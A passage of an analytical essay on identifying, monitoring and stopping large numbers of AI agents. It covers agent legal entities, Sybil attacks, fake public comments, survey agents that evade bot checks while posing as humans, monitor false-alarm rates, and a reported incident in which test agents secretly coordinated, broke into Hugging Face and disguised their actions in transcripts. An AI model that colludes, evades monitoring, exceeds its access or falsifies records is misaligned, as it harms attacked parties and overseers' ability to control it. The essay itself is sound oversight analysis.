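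Every act signed with a valid key or token would count as the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp couldn't, because the law would recognise nobody inside it. Its owners would normally risk only what they had put in. Courts could hold owners liable for more if they had ordered the harm, used the A-corp to hide a fraud or left it with too little money.

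Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to insist on dealing with A-corps because they want someone to sue. But a pedestrian can't choose which company's vehicle hits them, and a money launderer prefers a partner who can't be traced. So they think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to be registered, and require businesses to check that they are.

This would provide much of what thin identity requires. The argument that it would also provide thick identity rests on scarcity. Whatever an agent's goals are, it needs money and computing power to pursue them, and these would belong to the A-corp. A manager that gave the key to an agent with other goals could lose everything, so it would have reason to be careful. Suppose a user has told one Claude session to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul session holds the key, it might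 let the other compare the prices of cars to the airport but not buy a ticket. Managers that misjudged their helpers would run out of money, and their A-corps would fail. The surviving A-corps would be those whose members worked towards the same goals, as with firms in a market.

### Whether scarcity would make agents coherent

A fine deters a calculating agent only if it expects to lose more than it gains:

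chance of being caught × assets it could lose > gain from the offence

If an A-corp held $1,000 and had an even chance of being caught, any offence worth more than $500 would be profitable. An owner could exploit this by setting up many A-corps with little money in each. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and the need for capital would discourage this. Those barriers would work if the law set them high enough for the damage an agent could do, but then the law would be preventing the abuse. Scarcity alone would make a cheap, empty A-corp more attractive.

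How much a fine affects the agent also depends on who gets to use the assets. They belong to a human, who can take them out as dividends, and Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner won't naturally want to spend them on whatever the AI prefers. They suggest that an owner might pay an AI that manages well something like a salary, by letting it use part of the money for its own purposes. Without that salary, a fine would affect the agent only by making its assigned work harder. That might be enough to deter an agent devoted to its work, but such an agent would be less likely to need deterring.

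Scarcity also works only on agents that look ahead. A manager with a year's work to do has reason to protect next month's budget, but a helper that will exist for ten seconds doesn't, unless it cares what happens to the A-corp afterwards. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps with loyal helpers to outlast the others. For this to select for loyalty, A-corps would have to differ in how loyal their helpers are, and survivors would have to pass that loyalty on. But if most A-corps run on the same few models, a failed A-corp's replacement will probably run on the same weights. The pressure would then fall on developers, who would improve whatever kept A-corps in business, which could include the ability to avoid getting caught.

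A manager's checks for bad aims in its own copies would not be very reliable either, since the manager would probably share the copies' blind spots. Judging by Kohli's panel, using a different model as the checker might help only a little.

Experience with company agents supports part of the argument. Prosus found that an agent could get round access controls by asking another agent for data it couldn't access itself. The company now favours structures in which helpers answer to one lead agent, which collects the necessary approvals. This resembles the hierarchy that Arbel and colleagues predict, but Prosus' engineers designed it rather than it emerging from agents protecting a budget. A-corps would probably make money and authority much easier to trace. The claim that they would also make goals coherent is still a conjecture, and it fits agents that run for years far better than those most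 people use in 2026.

### Other objections

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime and would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that a country can require registration as a condition for selling in its market or buying computing power there. Registration should work for agents that need large amounts of rented hardware, but it would be less effective against a small open model on a criminal's own computer.

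They also consider the objection that they treat software as if it had wants and fears. They reply that they mean only behaviour. An agent that changes its plans when a plan becomes more costly will respond to a fine, whether or not it feels anything. This answers the philosophical objection but not the practical question of whether agents behave so consistently.

A more serious worry is that an agent might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and that owning property would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that legal authorities could at least see and seize those held by an A-corp. They add that an agent that could prosper honestly would have less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps with a stake in the legal order might help to defend it. The point about visibility is persuasive, but the other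 A-corps would be harder to rely on if they ran on the same model, because they might rebel at the same time.

Finally, successful A-corps could gradually come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that automation will make somebody rich anyway, probably a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. They add that people would keep their votes and could ban A-corps from critical industries. Their response assumes that voters and governments would remain willing and able to tax the country's wealthiest organisations, but they have not always managed to tax human-run ones.

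### Identifiers, registers and tokens

An A-corp is a label for a group of agents. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues had proposed labelling each instance. A session with a chatbot, for example, would have its own identifier, and anyone dealing with it could look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They compare this to aircraft, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 but also leads to facts about all 747s.

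Standards bodies have mostly started with permissions. OAuth, a standard published in 2012, lets a service give a program a token that specifies what the program may do and for how long, so the user doesn't have to hand over a password. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reported in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that existing methods suit an agent working within one company but leave gaps when agents pass tasks to agents at other companies. In February 2026 a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project on identity and authorisation for agents, also building on existing standards.

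All these approaches work less well when agents fork or last only seconds:

| Approach | What it labels | When an agent forks | When an agent lasts seconds |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Instance identifiers | One session | Both copies have the same identifier until the platform issues a new one | The record remains, but there is nothing left to stop or penalise |
| A-corp register | An owner and a pool of assets | The A-corp answers for both copies, and the register doesn't show which one acted | The A-corp remains and can still pay |
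| Permission tokens | A right to do something | Both copies can use the same token | The token may outlast the agent |

A forked copy starts with the original's name and keys, so instance identifiers can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the platform has to give at least one of them a new identifier when the fork happens and record which agent it came from. Investigators could then trace a copy back through earlier forks to the original. They would still need a rule for acts left unfinished at the fork, which either copy might complete.

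For short-lived agents, speed conflicts with control. Arbel and colleagues expect a check against the register to take 100–300 milliseconds. A helper that made twenty outside requests in ten seconds would take 2–6 seconds longer if each one were checked. A business could skip the checks by accepting any correctly signed token until it expired. But a token valid for an hour would outlast a ten-second helper by more than 59 minutes, and anyone who had copied it could use it during that time. Tokens that last only a minute reduce the danger, but agents with longer tasks need them renewed repeatedly.

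The number of checks could also be very large. Arbel and colleagues say that browsers already verify websites on a similar scale. They cite more than 4 billion requests a day to Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites and, until August 2025, also answered requests about whether those certificates were still valid. If 100 million agents each made one checked request a minute, the register would have to answer 144 billion a day, about 36 times as many. It could spread the load over many computers, as websites do, but each would need an up-to-date list of cancelled tokens.

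In the network story, the defence contractor's router accepted a default password. Any of the three approaches would have helped if the router had required credentials instead. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave out the identifier, and the only remedy is for other services to refuse unlabelled agents. A valid label identifies only the account or A-corp behind the agent, and proving that the account or A-corp belongs to a real person is a separate problem.

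## When copies pass as many people

Elections, petitions, product reviews, public consultations and follower counts all treat each identity as a separate person. This works as long as an extra identity costs more than it is worth. An agency that receives 20,000 different letters could once assume that thousands of people had cared enough to write, because nobody could write them all alone. When identities are cheap, the size of a fake crowd depends on money:

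fake identities = budget / cost of each identity

Agents have made it very cheap to write letters in bulk. At the token prices in Epoch AI's example of Apple's engineers, an agent running on Kimi could write a million different 200-word letters for about $3,200, though it would still need a million believable names for the signatures.

### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Computer scientists took the name from a 1973 book about a woman said to have multiple personalities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur studied the problem in networks of computers that store files for one another. Such a network keeps each file on several machines in case one fails or its operator cheats. If a single machine has joined under several names, all the copies may be on that machine.

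Without a trusted authority to say who is who, the network can test each newcomer directly. It might set a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a few seconds, so that one machine can't solve two in the time allowed. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, which gives a stronger attacker room to cheat:

identities an attacker can present = attacker's resources / weakest honest member's resources

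A server 1,000 times as fast as the slowest phone on the network can therefore pass as 1,000 phones. The network must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise one machine can pass the test any number of times, each time under a new name.

The network could instead accept newcomers if existing members vouch for them. If five members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with five fake members can admit any number of others. Even one weak machine can gain many identities if members test newcomers at different times. In a network with 10,000 honest members, it can present a different identity to each group of five and get 2,000 identities accepted.

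Douceur concludes that large networks can't by themselves meet the conditions for preventing the attack, so they need an authority that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he gives no method for ensuring each member gets only one certificate. In practice somebody has to check in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority must also cancel lost and stolen identities.

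Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. Douceur describes a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisations that hand out those addresses. Websites do something similar when they count each phone number or social media account as one person.

### Fake public comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Tali Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

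An industry group called Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 49 cents each. The companies it hired were supposed to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but they made up responses and signed them with real people's names, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports. One company took its names from a data breach. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used automated software to send 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and another 1.6 million came from a source investigators couldn't identify. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

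The two sides had nearly the same number of fakes, and the FCC went ahead with the repeal. The case shows that huge fake crowds were possible before capable agents existed, but not that they changed the decision.

According to Schneier on Security (2021), investigators detected the scheme because it was fairly crude, but AI could produce comments that seem genuine. Repeated wording is one of the most easily spotted signs of a mass campaign. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency sometimes publishes one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. An agent that words every letter differently would make this grouping much harder.

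Until September 2026, one person could inflate the count of public comments on a US government proposal without writing any extra letters. Regulations.gov, the government's site for public comments, asked people who attached a file how many people it represented, and added whatever number they gave to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested the form on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a different proposal, for which the site had published about 165,000. The government removed the question on 4 September but left the old totals in place. The site still lists 656,575 comments received and four published for an order about one model of Airbus aircraft.

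In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution regulator rejected a plan to add fees to gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a platform whose company advertises its use of AI. Most items on the regulator's agenda attract fewer than six comments. Staff wrote to a small sample of the senders to check, and five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026).

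That sample is too small to estimate how many of the emails were fake. CiviClick's chief executive says AI didn't write the letters in this campaign and that people may have forgotten sending them. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article, describes a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area in which ten residents said they hadn't sent the messages bearing their names. In both places, the best evidence of fraud is the use of real people's names without permission, as in 2017, and it is unclear how much AI contributed.

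### How many people were behind Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in January 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. It also had no way to check that an agent was an AI, so people could post as agents.

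Most of the registered agents never took part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000 of them, or 12%, had posted or commented. Some of the active ones clearly had the same operator. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the same instruction for creating a digital token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), 31% of the 22,020 agents from the first days belonged to groups of agents with nearly identical names, the largest with 167 members.

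By contrast, *Form Without Function* (2026) infers that Moltbook had no bot farms and consisted of independent pairs of one human and one agent. It examined 106,916 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that were linked to agents' profiles, and all but eight were linked to exactly one agent. The inference assumes that each X account belongs to a different person, and a Sybil attack exploits that assumption. The paper classifies 71% of the accounts as ghosts, and at least half had no followers. One operator could have opened a hundred of them. Wiz's 17,000 owners are also accounts, so the number of people could be lower than 17,000.

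Moltbook therefore showed that someone can inflate a count of agents with almost no effort. It is much weaker evidence that agents can fool people about public opinion, since visitors knew the site was meant for AI. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of agents will join online communities, imitate their members and make an opinion look more popular than it is. This is a forecast based on what the technology can do, and they say the eventual effect is not settled.

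### AI agents in online surveys

Online surveys offer better evidence, because researchers have measured both what agents can do and how often they appear. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that fills in surveys as an invented person. It started each survey with an age, income, education and home state, and remembered its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitated mouse movements and typed with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch careless respondents. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17.

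This showed that an agent could pass the usual checks in 2025, but it did not show that agents were taking surveys in large numbers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstated the problem and mixed up different risks. Two of the critics had worked for or advised Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants.

Prolific also paid for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents. It found that agents made up 1% or less of respondents on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they made up 11–16%. The suspicious answers there were poor, more like those of old-fashioned scripts than those of language models. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that nobody outside Prolific could verify the result because the company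 hadn't shared its detection tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven survey platforms using methods that others can inspect. They tried 12 tests on several kinds of agent and on 211 people they watched in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely failed. One hid an instruction in transparent text that only software would read. The most effective checked for typing that was too fast or too regular.

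| Who answered | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
| :- | -: | -: |
| People watched in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These figures may be too high because a person who pastes an answer from elsewhere can also fail, which may partly explain why they are higher than in Prolific's study. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 people per platform, and the difference between Prolific and the people watched in person could be due to chance.

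The suspicious answers changed a result. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than did the people watched in person (2.33 compared with 0.86). After Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk rating fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### If copies could vote

No country lets software agents vote, but Shulman and Bostrom considered what would happen if digital minds had a moral claim to political rights. Giving each mind one vote fails if minds can copy themselves at will. If 1% of voters each made 99 copies that shared their views, the group would have just over half of all the votes. Seven rounds of doubling would produce more than enough copies, and with sufficient hardware they might take less than a day.

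A government could limit copying, for example by licensing each new mind. It would then need to find unlicensed copies, and it would be controlling reproduction in a way most people would reject for humans. A waiting period before new minds could vote would only delay the takeover, since a group could make its copies years in advance.

A second possibility is for all the copies of one mind to share its vote. A hundred copies would have a hundredth of a vote each, so copying would bring no advantage. This seems fair when the copies are new, but after 20 years of separate lives they might disagree as much as siblings do and still have a hundredth of a vote each. Officials would also need a record of which mind each copy came from, because a copy that hid its origin could claim a full vote.

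Votes could also have different weights. If the purpose of voting is to pool information, the formula for correlated errors would give a hundred copies about two votes between them when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. But votes also protect people's interests, and a hundred minds that can suffer have separate interests even if they agree about everything. The same rule would also reduce the voting power of humans who think like their neighbours. A legislature could instead give digital minds as a group a fixed share of its seats. This would protect humans from being outvoted, but each new digital mind would reduce the influence of the others.

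### Raising the cost of an identity

The simplest defence against today's fake crowds is to charge for each comment. If the FCC had charged $1 per comment, the student would have needed $7.7 million. But the industry campaign would have cost only about three times what it did, which a group of large companies could probably have afforded. The charge would also have kept out some people with real opinions but little money.

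Rate limits slow mass registration without charging anyone. If Moltbook had allowed ten new agents an hour from each internet address, registering 1.5 million from one address would have taken 17 years. An operator with 1,000 addresses could have done it in just over six days. Such limits stop casual abuse, but a determined attacker can often rent more addresses, phone numbers or accounts.

A high cost can protect a survey even when detection fails. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and they never caught it, though its designer didn't attempt one of the five tests. Each survey took the agent 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, for a payment of $1. Nobody would run it to earn money, but someone who wanted to distort a poll might, since 1,000 fake respondents would cost only about $5,200 after subtracting the payments. They would still have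 to enroll the agents, and the platforms with low failure rates use procedures that appear to make it difficult to enroll large numbers. The agent will cost less to run as models get cheaper.

### Checking how someone behaves

Checking only the text of survey answers is no longer a very useful way to detect AI agents. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing when an agent answered a whole survey as a consistent invented person. Checking behaviour across the survey worked better, but the paper notes that an agent's operator can hide any single sign that it is an AI by adding an instruction to the prompt.

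All six agents built by experts who hadn't seen the tests failed them, while the one built with full knowledge of the tests passed. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests. A site that uses the same published test for years gives attackers time to prepare.

Behaviour checks also reject some real people. If 2.4% of humans fail, a consultation with 100,000 real participants would wrongly reject 2,400 of them. People who dictate their answers or use software for a disability might fail more often, because they don't type in the usual way. None of these tests detects one human who answers several times.

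### One credential per person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a certificate that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, would check each applicant and give out only one credential per person. The holder could then use it on many websites under a different pseudonym on each. One way to do this is to calculate the pseudonym from a secret number stored on the holder's phone:

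pseudonym = hash(secret number, name of the website)

A hash is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given website, so the website can refuse them a second account. Their pseudonyms on different websites are unrelated, so the websites can't compare their records. A cryptographic proof shows that the secret number belongs to a valid credential without disclosing the number.

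This is the authority that Douceur argued was necessary, with added privacy. The best-known attempt to build something like it is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It scans people's irises to prevent anyone from registering twice, and had registered more than 10 million people by 2025. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting iris data, partly because people can't change their eyes if the data leaks. By the end of 2026, EU countries are due to offer residents digital identity wallets, which could support similar credentials without an iris scan.

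A credential shows that a person exists, but its holder can rent it out or hand it to an agent. If people would rent theirs for $5 each, the $4.2 million spent on the FCC campaign would have bought 840,000 identities instead of 8.5 million, and the organisers would have had to deal with 840,000 people, some of whom might have revealed the scheme. That is a large improvement, though 840,000 false comments could still mislead an agency.

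Credentials also exclude people who lack documents or a suitable phone, and those who don't trust the issuer. An issuer that can refuse or cancel a credential could shut someone out of much of the internet. If there are several issuers, one person may get a credential from each and so have a handful of identities instead of one. That may be acceptable for an online poll, but not for an election.

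### Duties to say that one is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the duty to inform people still began on 2 August 2026. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and the amendments gave systems already on the market a few more months to add them.

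China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, are narrower. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and engage with users emotionally, such as virtual companions, and require providers to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI. Separate Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In the United States, California's Bot Act of 2019 requires anyone who uses an automated account to influence people about politics or purchases to disclose that the account is automated.

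These laws mainly protect someone who is talking to an AI. They are less useful to an official counting comments, because an agent that fills in a form may not be interacting with a person. In the Southern California case, the emails arrived under residents' names, so there was no bot account to label.

Some agents disclose that they are AI even when no law requires it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents that operate a web browser often did so and refused to answer surveys meant for people. But Westwood's agent hid its identity after being told to answer like a human, so voluntary disclosure mostly identifies agents whose operators aren't trying to deceive anyone.

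Even if every agent truthfully discloses that it is AI, an agency can't tell from this how many people the agents represent. A thousand agents may represent 1,000 people who each asked for help with a letter, or one person who started them all. To tell these cases apart, the agency needs to know who the principals are.

Pollsters can avoid this problem by inviting only people picked at random from a list of residents, since invented identities won't receive invitations. Westwood recommends that researchers rethink their reliance on surveys that almost anyone can join. Random samples cost more, though, and some of the people invited may still pass the questions to an agent. Random sampling also cannot replace a public consultation, which is supposed to be open to anyone affected by a rule.

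## Monitoring and stopping large numbers of agents

Operators need to know what agents are doing as well as whose they are. A person can follow one agent's work as it happens, but not the work of thousands, so software does most of the monitoring. Anthropic has published figures on its internal use of such monitoring.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases went to people each week.

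These figures give a rough rate of work:

actions per agent per day = 1,000,000,000 / (30,000 × 31) = about 1,075

That is one action per agent every 80 seconds. The true rate is lower if the billion decisions include some from Anthropic's other platforms. If each check takes two seconds, screening every action delays an agent by about 36 minutes a day, which is fairly little.

The monitor blocked about 21,000 actions during the month, or nearly 700 a day. People saw 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. If each takes ten minutes to read, one person can read 50 in about a day, but reading all 100,000 would take about 420 people working full time. Employees also see some of what their own agents produce, so these 50 transcripts aren't the only human check.

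All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor figures like these. Until then, comparing companies is difficult. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* says OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour the day before Anthropic published its figures. Comparing those six reports with Anthropic's 21,000 blocked actions doesn't show which company had the safer agents, because a report describes an investigated case and a block may be a false alarm.

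### False alarms among a billion actions

A monitor that wrongly blocks one harmless action in 100,000 sounds very accurate. Over a billion actions it produces 10,000 false alarms, or more than 300 a day. Whether people can find the real cases among them depends on how many real cases there are:

share of alarms that are real = real cases caught / (real cases caught + false alarms)

The table applies this to a billion actions of which 100 are harmful, with a monitor that catches 90 of the 100.

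| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| :- | -: | -: |
| One in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| One in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 8% |
| One in 10 million | 100 | 47% |

At one error per 100,000, a person would have to check about 112 alarms to find one real case. After a few hundred false alarms, that person may well start dismissing them without much thought.

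Anthropic's monitor blocked 21,000 actions. Its false-alarm rate was at most about one in 47,000, which would mean every block was a mistake. If the rate was one in 100,000, nearly half of the blocks were false alarms. An operator can't tell from the number of blocks how many harmful actions the monitor missed, but can estimate this by planting known examples of bad behaviour and counting how many the monitor catches. Planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones, though.

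Checking in stages reduces the number of alarms people have to review. If a second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, 10,000 false alarms and 90 real cases become 100 and 81, a total that a person can read. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both run on the same model, since identical monitors tend to share errors. The second check also can't recover the ten harmful actions that the first one missed.

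### How much people can review

If people spent ten seconds approving each of the billion actions a month, the work would take about 16,000 full-time staff. An operator might instead require approval only for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. If the share were the same for Anthropic's internal agents, people would have to approve 8 million actions a month, which would take about 130 full-time staff.

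Users approve each step less often as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise one agent, but it is much harder with 20 running at once, because the user has to be looking at the right agent at the right moment.

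People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among customers' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve them all. The figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the actions.

Agents can reduce the need for monitoring by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, and the agent then has to wait for an answer. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of its own staff in which an agent sat idle for 80% of an interactive session while it waited for a person. An agent that never waited could do up to five times as much in the same time, so operators have a strong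 incentive to remove the person.

The same study found that agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. At that ratio, 30,000 agents running around the clock would need about 21,000 employees on 40-hour weeks. Anthropic almost certainly has far fewer, so the ratio and the 30,000 figure probably count different things. The study may leave out time that agents spend waiting, or agents that other software starts.

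Software companies have the longest experience of people checking large amounts of agents' work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to double their output of pull requests (changes submitted for review) with the help of AI. They reached the target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The number of people reviewing them grew much more slowly:

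| What the researchers measured | Before | By April 2026 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers were apparently already giving about as much careful attention as they could, and most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review.

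The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Their measures would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The flat rate could mean that the automated reviewers are good, or that human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead a company to undo a change. The Decoder reports that human code review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

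### What a check on each agent can miss

Some harmful behaviour can't be detected by reading any one agent's transcript. If an agent may spend up to $100 without approval, 1,000 agents that each spend $50 can spend $50,000 without breaking the rule. Ten thousand agents that each request one page from the same website can overload it. An agent with permission to read a confidential file may summarise it for a second agent, which has permission to write to a customer and includes the summary in its message.

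Monitoring many agents together can also reveal changes that are too small to notice in one agent. Suppose 1% of ordinary agents try to open a file they aren't allowed to see. Among 10,000 independent agents, about 100 will try, and the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If 300 try one morning, something has changed, perhaps because they all received a faulty instruction. A monitor that checks each agent separately would miss the change, because each attempt is a minor incident of a kind that happens every day.

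A monitor can look for links between agents by grouping them by something they share, such as the agent that started them, the account that pays for them, or the website they are contacting. Comparing every pair in detail is impractical, because 30,000 agents form about 450 million pairs. According to Mint, Anthropic says its monitoring is designed to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

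Grouping agents requires records that the company running the model may not have. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to tell which requests from a business customer belong to the same session, so its study examined individual actions and could not follow a customer's agent from start to finish, let alone a group. The customer can see more, because its own software starts the agents and can give every member of a group the same label. If a group uses models from several companies, each company sees only the requests sent to its own models.

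### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their ability to exploit security flaws. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

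Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the group and sent over a thousand messages. The attack began on 11 July, less than three days after the first message, so a weekly review of transcripts could easily have come too late. Many of the agents also had the same reason to cheat, because an error in the test had made their tasks impossible. That one error made hundreds of agents behave oddly in the same way, and they could then help one another.

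METR found that the agents achieved together what they couldn't have achieved alone. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. The other 21 had not, so stopping that agent would probably have left much of the group working.

Random checks could have found the group if the person checking had recognised what the agents were doing. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the group's 1,200 would have been 6% of them. A sample of ten would have missed the whole group about half the time, and a sample of 50 about 5% of the time. If OpenAI had launched 90,000, a sample of 50 would have missed the group about half the time. These chances apply to the whole five-day period. In the first hours, when the group had only 50 members, a random sample would very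 probably have missed them all.

The investigation also collected more material than its three investigators could read themselves. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". At ten seconds per message, one person would need about five working weeks to read the messages alone. Some of the record was also false, because in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it did, although only on a small scale. A monitor therefore needs some records that the agents can't alter.

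OpenAI noticed the incident late for reasons besides the number of agents. It says the models were running with reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. Monitoring fails if agents are not connected to the monitor or if nobody acts on its alarms.

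### Ways of limiting and stopping agents

Starting 1,000 agents takes about half a minute if the model is loaded and there is room. If each acts once every 80 seconds, as at Anthropic, they take 750 actions a minute between them. A person who needs ten minutes to notice a problem, understand it and respond will therefore be 7,500 actions behind. Limits that work without anyone's decision can act sooner, but each leaves something running:

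| Measure | How soon it affects 1,000 agents | What it leaves running |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cap on spawning | Before an extra agent starts | Every agent within the cap |
| Shared budget of $100 | About 4 minutes | Programs the agents have already started |
| Permissions that last an hour | Up to an hour | The agents, without those permissions |
| Revoked credentials | At the next check, once someone decides to revoke them | The agents, with any other credentials they have |
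| Shutdown of the whole group | Seconds to minutes, once someone decides | Agents outside the group as the operator has defined it |

A cap on spawning, the starting of further agents by an agent, always keeps up with creation because the service checks it before each start. Without one, agents that each start a copy every ten seconds would grow from one to 1,024 in 100 seconds, and to more than a million in 200 if there were enough chips. A cap on each agent's helpers is weaker than it looks when the helpers can start helpers too:

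largest group = 1 + w + w² + … + wᵈ

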